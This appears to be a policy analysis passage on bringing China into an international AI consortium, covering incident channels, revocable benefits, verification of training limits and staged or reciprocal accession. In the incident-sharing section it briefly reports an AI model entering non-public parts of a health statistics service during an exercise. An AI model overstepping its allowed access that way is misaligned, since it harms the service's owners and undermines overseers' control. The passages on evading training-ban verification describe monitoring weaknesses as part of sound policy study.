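Even the September commitments lack basic operating details. The fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and it is unclear what notice each side would give the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

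Both governments had also promised another exchange by the end of November. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The governments may have meant the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen to count as that exchange.

The AI talks are also tied to trade. China and the United States held the first session in September as part of their economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a dispute over tariffs could stop the talks. Similarly, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

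Both governments have said in writing that they want to talk about AI accidents, but neither has yet made a promise about AI whose breach the other could clearly detect. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, has said that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which is roughly what a consortium with binding rules would be.

### Benefits the members could take back

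The EU can suspend most of what it gives a country, but the benefits of an AI consortium range from some that members could switch off in minutes to others they could never take back.

Members can withdraw access to a model most easily when it runs on their own computers. In 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Foreign customers who had done nothing wrong lost the models too. The episode shows that members could enforce conditions on this kind of access, and also why China would hesitate to run its hospitals or factories on such models.

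Members could cut off rented computing power just as quickly. They could not recover chips they had already exported, but the chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so stopping further deliveries would hurt more each year.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are different because they are easy to copy and keep. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a cheap portable drive, and an ordinary fast office connection could copy it in a little over two hours. If China received the weights and then broke the rules, the consortium could expel it, but China would still have the weights.

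Model weights lose value as they age. At the recent pace of progress, if a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, an equally capable one would take about 10²⁵ two years later, so the members would lose much less by giving China a two-year-old model than a new one. Training methods stay valuable for longer because researchers build on them. An engineer can explain a better method in an afternoon, and the people who hear it can use it in every later model.

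Benefits that the members cannot take back would permanently improve China's outside option, but China could not recover what it gave up either. If it stopped frontier training for a year and the members then cheated, it would have lost a year of research and probably some of its best engineers. Each side therefore has a reason to want the other to go first.

### What policing a ban on outside training would take

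A ban on training outside the consortium is only as effective as the members' ability to detect a breach, which depends heavily on where they set the limit. The table shows the estimated requirements for a secret run completed within 90 days on Nvidia H100 chips operating at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Newer chips would need less electricity.

| Operations in the run | H100s needed | Electricity needed |
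| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁷ (Forethought's limit) | about 320,000 | about 450 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ (more than most Claude models of 2026 took) | about 32,000 | about 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's limit) | about 320 | about 0.45 megawatts |

Satellites can photograph the large power lines and cooling equipment that a 450-megawatt site needs, but a 0.45-megawatt site fits inside an ordinary commercial building. MIRI's draft deals with this by setting a low threshold for registering chips, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach its limit. Forethought's limit is much easier to police, but it would restrain countries little at present, because a country could obey it and still train a model as good as most of today's best.

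*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways of detecting illegal training or secret data centres. Some, such as satellite images, need no permission from the suspected country, while others need inspectors on the ground or special features in the chips. Each can be evaded in known ways, so a serious system would combine several.

Inspectors could check what the chips at a country's declared sites are doing without seeing everything. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on, while the developer keeps a log of its training runs. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and ask the developer to show which run in the log produced their fingerprints. They could also repeat a short stretch of that run to see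 whether the numbers matched.

Checking a small random sample of chips can reveal cheating. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2 per cent, for banned training. If inspectors check 150 chips, the chance that they miss every misused chip is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. The same number of checks would be enough if the country had declared ten million chips and misused the same share.

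The arithmetic does not help with chips that the country never declared. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips as fast as H100s worked together, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. Inspectors would therefore begin without a reliable count of the chips they were supposed to watch. They could count new chips at SMIC's factories if China let them in.

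Changes in how companies train models make compliance harder to verify. Much of training now consists of a model attempting problems and learning from the results, and these attempts look much like ordinary customer use. Developers can also spread a training run across distant sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model across three continents, although the run used only about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶.

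In the most thorough recent study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. They think governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but much of the equipment does not yet exist or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

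China would also need to trust the equipment. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied this. A monitoring feature designed in California would raise the same suspicion, so separate devices that both sides could take apart look more promising.

With a few years of serious development, an inspection system could probably catch a very large secret run, or a smaller one at a declared site. It probably could not rule out a hidden run near MIRI's limit, and it would do little to stop people from thinking of better methods.

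### Four steps into the consortium

Staged accession would let China and the members test each other before either took its biggest risk. These four steps run from the least risky form of cooperation to the riskiest, though no proposal sets out exactly this sequence.

| Step | China's condition | What members can withdraw | Who could cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident sharing | Report serious accidents and attacks involving its models | Future warnings | Either side, by keeping quiet |
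| Supervised use of models | Use them through approved institutions, with records, and not train rivals on the answers | All further access | Chinese users, by copying the models' abilities; the hosts, by spying on users |
| Compute at monitored sites | Declare its own large clusters and keep to the training limit | All further computing time | China, at hidden sites; members, by breaking the limit themselves |
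| Votes and shared weights | Several years of verified compliance | Votes and new weights, but not old ones | Anyone with a copy of the weights |

**Incident sharing** is partly in place, because the September channel has the same purpose. China got the channel without meeting any conditions. That is sensible, since members would want Chinese warnings even if China met none of their other demands. The two governments would first have to decide what to report. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes. A definition of reportable incidents would settle whether the United States should tell China about something like that.

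A channel for reporting incidents would prove very little about whether a government is complying. If it reports nothing, there may have been no incidents, or it may be hiding them. The channel is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Still, some incidents come to light later, and a government that had reported them promptly would have earned some trust.

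**Supervised use** gives the members good control, but it may not interest China much. China's own models are only months behind, and according to Bessent, its companies have placed few orders even for the H200 chips they are allowed to buy. The hosts would also see what Chinese institutions were asking. The members would be right to worry about distillation, because cutting off access does not recover the answers a user has already collected. Limits on volume would reduce the loss but make the offer less attractive.

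Giving China access to computing power at monitored sites is the most useful step for both sides, because computing power is what China most lacks and the members can cut off access. They can do so only if the sites are outside China, since the Chinese government could expel inspectors from sites on its soil and keep the chips. But using sites abroad would require Chinese companies to send their code and data to places where the United States might read them. Inspectors also can't conclude from a clean record at a monitored site that China is complying elsewhere. The members should therefore release computing power slowly, as inspectors become more confident that they have found China's large clusters.

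This step would also require the United States to reverse part of its current policy, since the November restrictions were meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. In principle that helps, because China can see what it would gain. But China would have to believe that a government that had just imposed these restrictions would not restore them after lifting them.

China should not receive votes and model weights at the same time, because members could suspend its vote, as the Council of Europe did with Russia's, but could never recover a copied model. It could reasonably receive votes along with monitored compute, which would also make the arrangement less humiliating. Weights should come last, and perhaps not at all. Forethought's idea of splitting the encrypted model between several founders could make sharing safer, provided that nobody ever assembled a readable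 copy outside the agreed sites.

The members would have one advantage over the EU after admitting a country, because AI models go out of date. China would have to keep complying after it joined to get each new model or next year's computing time.

### Steps that bind existing members too

The ladder requires China to prove itself to existing members without requiring them to do the same. Under a reciprocal version, they would take on the same duty at the same time, and China would immediately get their restraint in exchange for its compliance. This version would depend much less on a promise that a later president could break, and it would avoid the unequal treatment that Russia resented.

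China and the United States are already party to one arrangement of this kind. Both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and international inspectors visit declared chemical plants in both countries. But Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from taking samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress was that cautious about chemical plants, it would be at least as cautious about the data centres that hold America's best models.

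| Step | What both sides would do | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident sharing | Report incidents under one definition | Reports reveal weaknesses that the other side could attack |
| Use of models | Let outside testers examine models before release | Testers could learn methods that nobody can take back |
| Compute | Declare large sites and admit inspectors | The United States has far more to expose, and China could still hide clusters |
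| Votes and weights | Set training limits jointly | Either side could block a change that the other thought urgent |

The objection about compute is the most serious. Inspectors who know the layout of a data centre could help their government sabotage it or steal from it. Because the United States has most of the world's AI chips, it would have more sites at risk, and US officials would see equal inspection as unequal. The leader would also lose more under a common limit, since it would give up its lead.

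Two changes would ease these objections. Inspectors could come from a neutral body and use equipment that reports only whether a site complies with the limit. The countries could also begin with new data centres, designed for inspection, before opening the ones that already hold their most valuable models.

Reciprocity seems better suited to duties that reduce a shared danger, such as reporting incidents and respecting a training limit. Staged conditions that apply only to China are better suited to benefits that the members own and China wants, such as chips. A consortium could use both by inspecting everyone and giving China computing power in stages as the inspections went well. The United States would have to accept foreign checks on its own laboratories before it could demand them of China, and its stated policy as of November 2026 is to refuse such checks.
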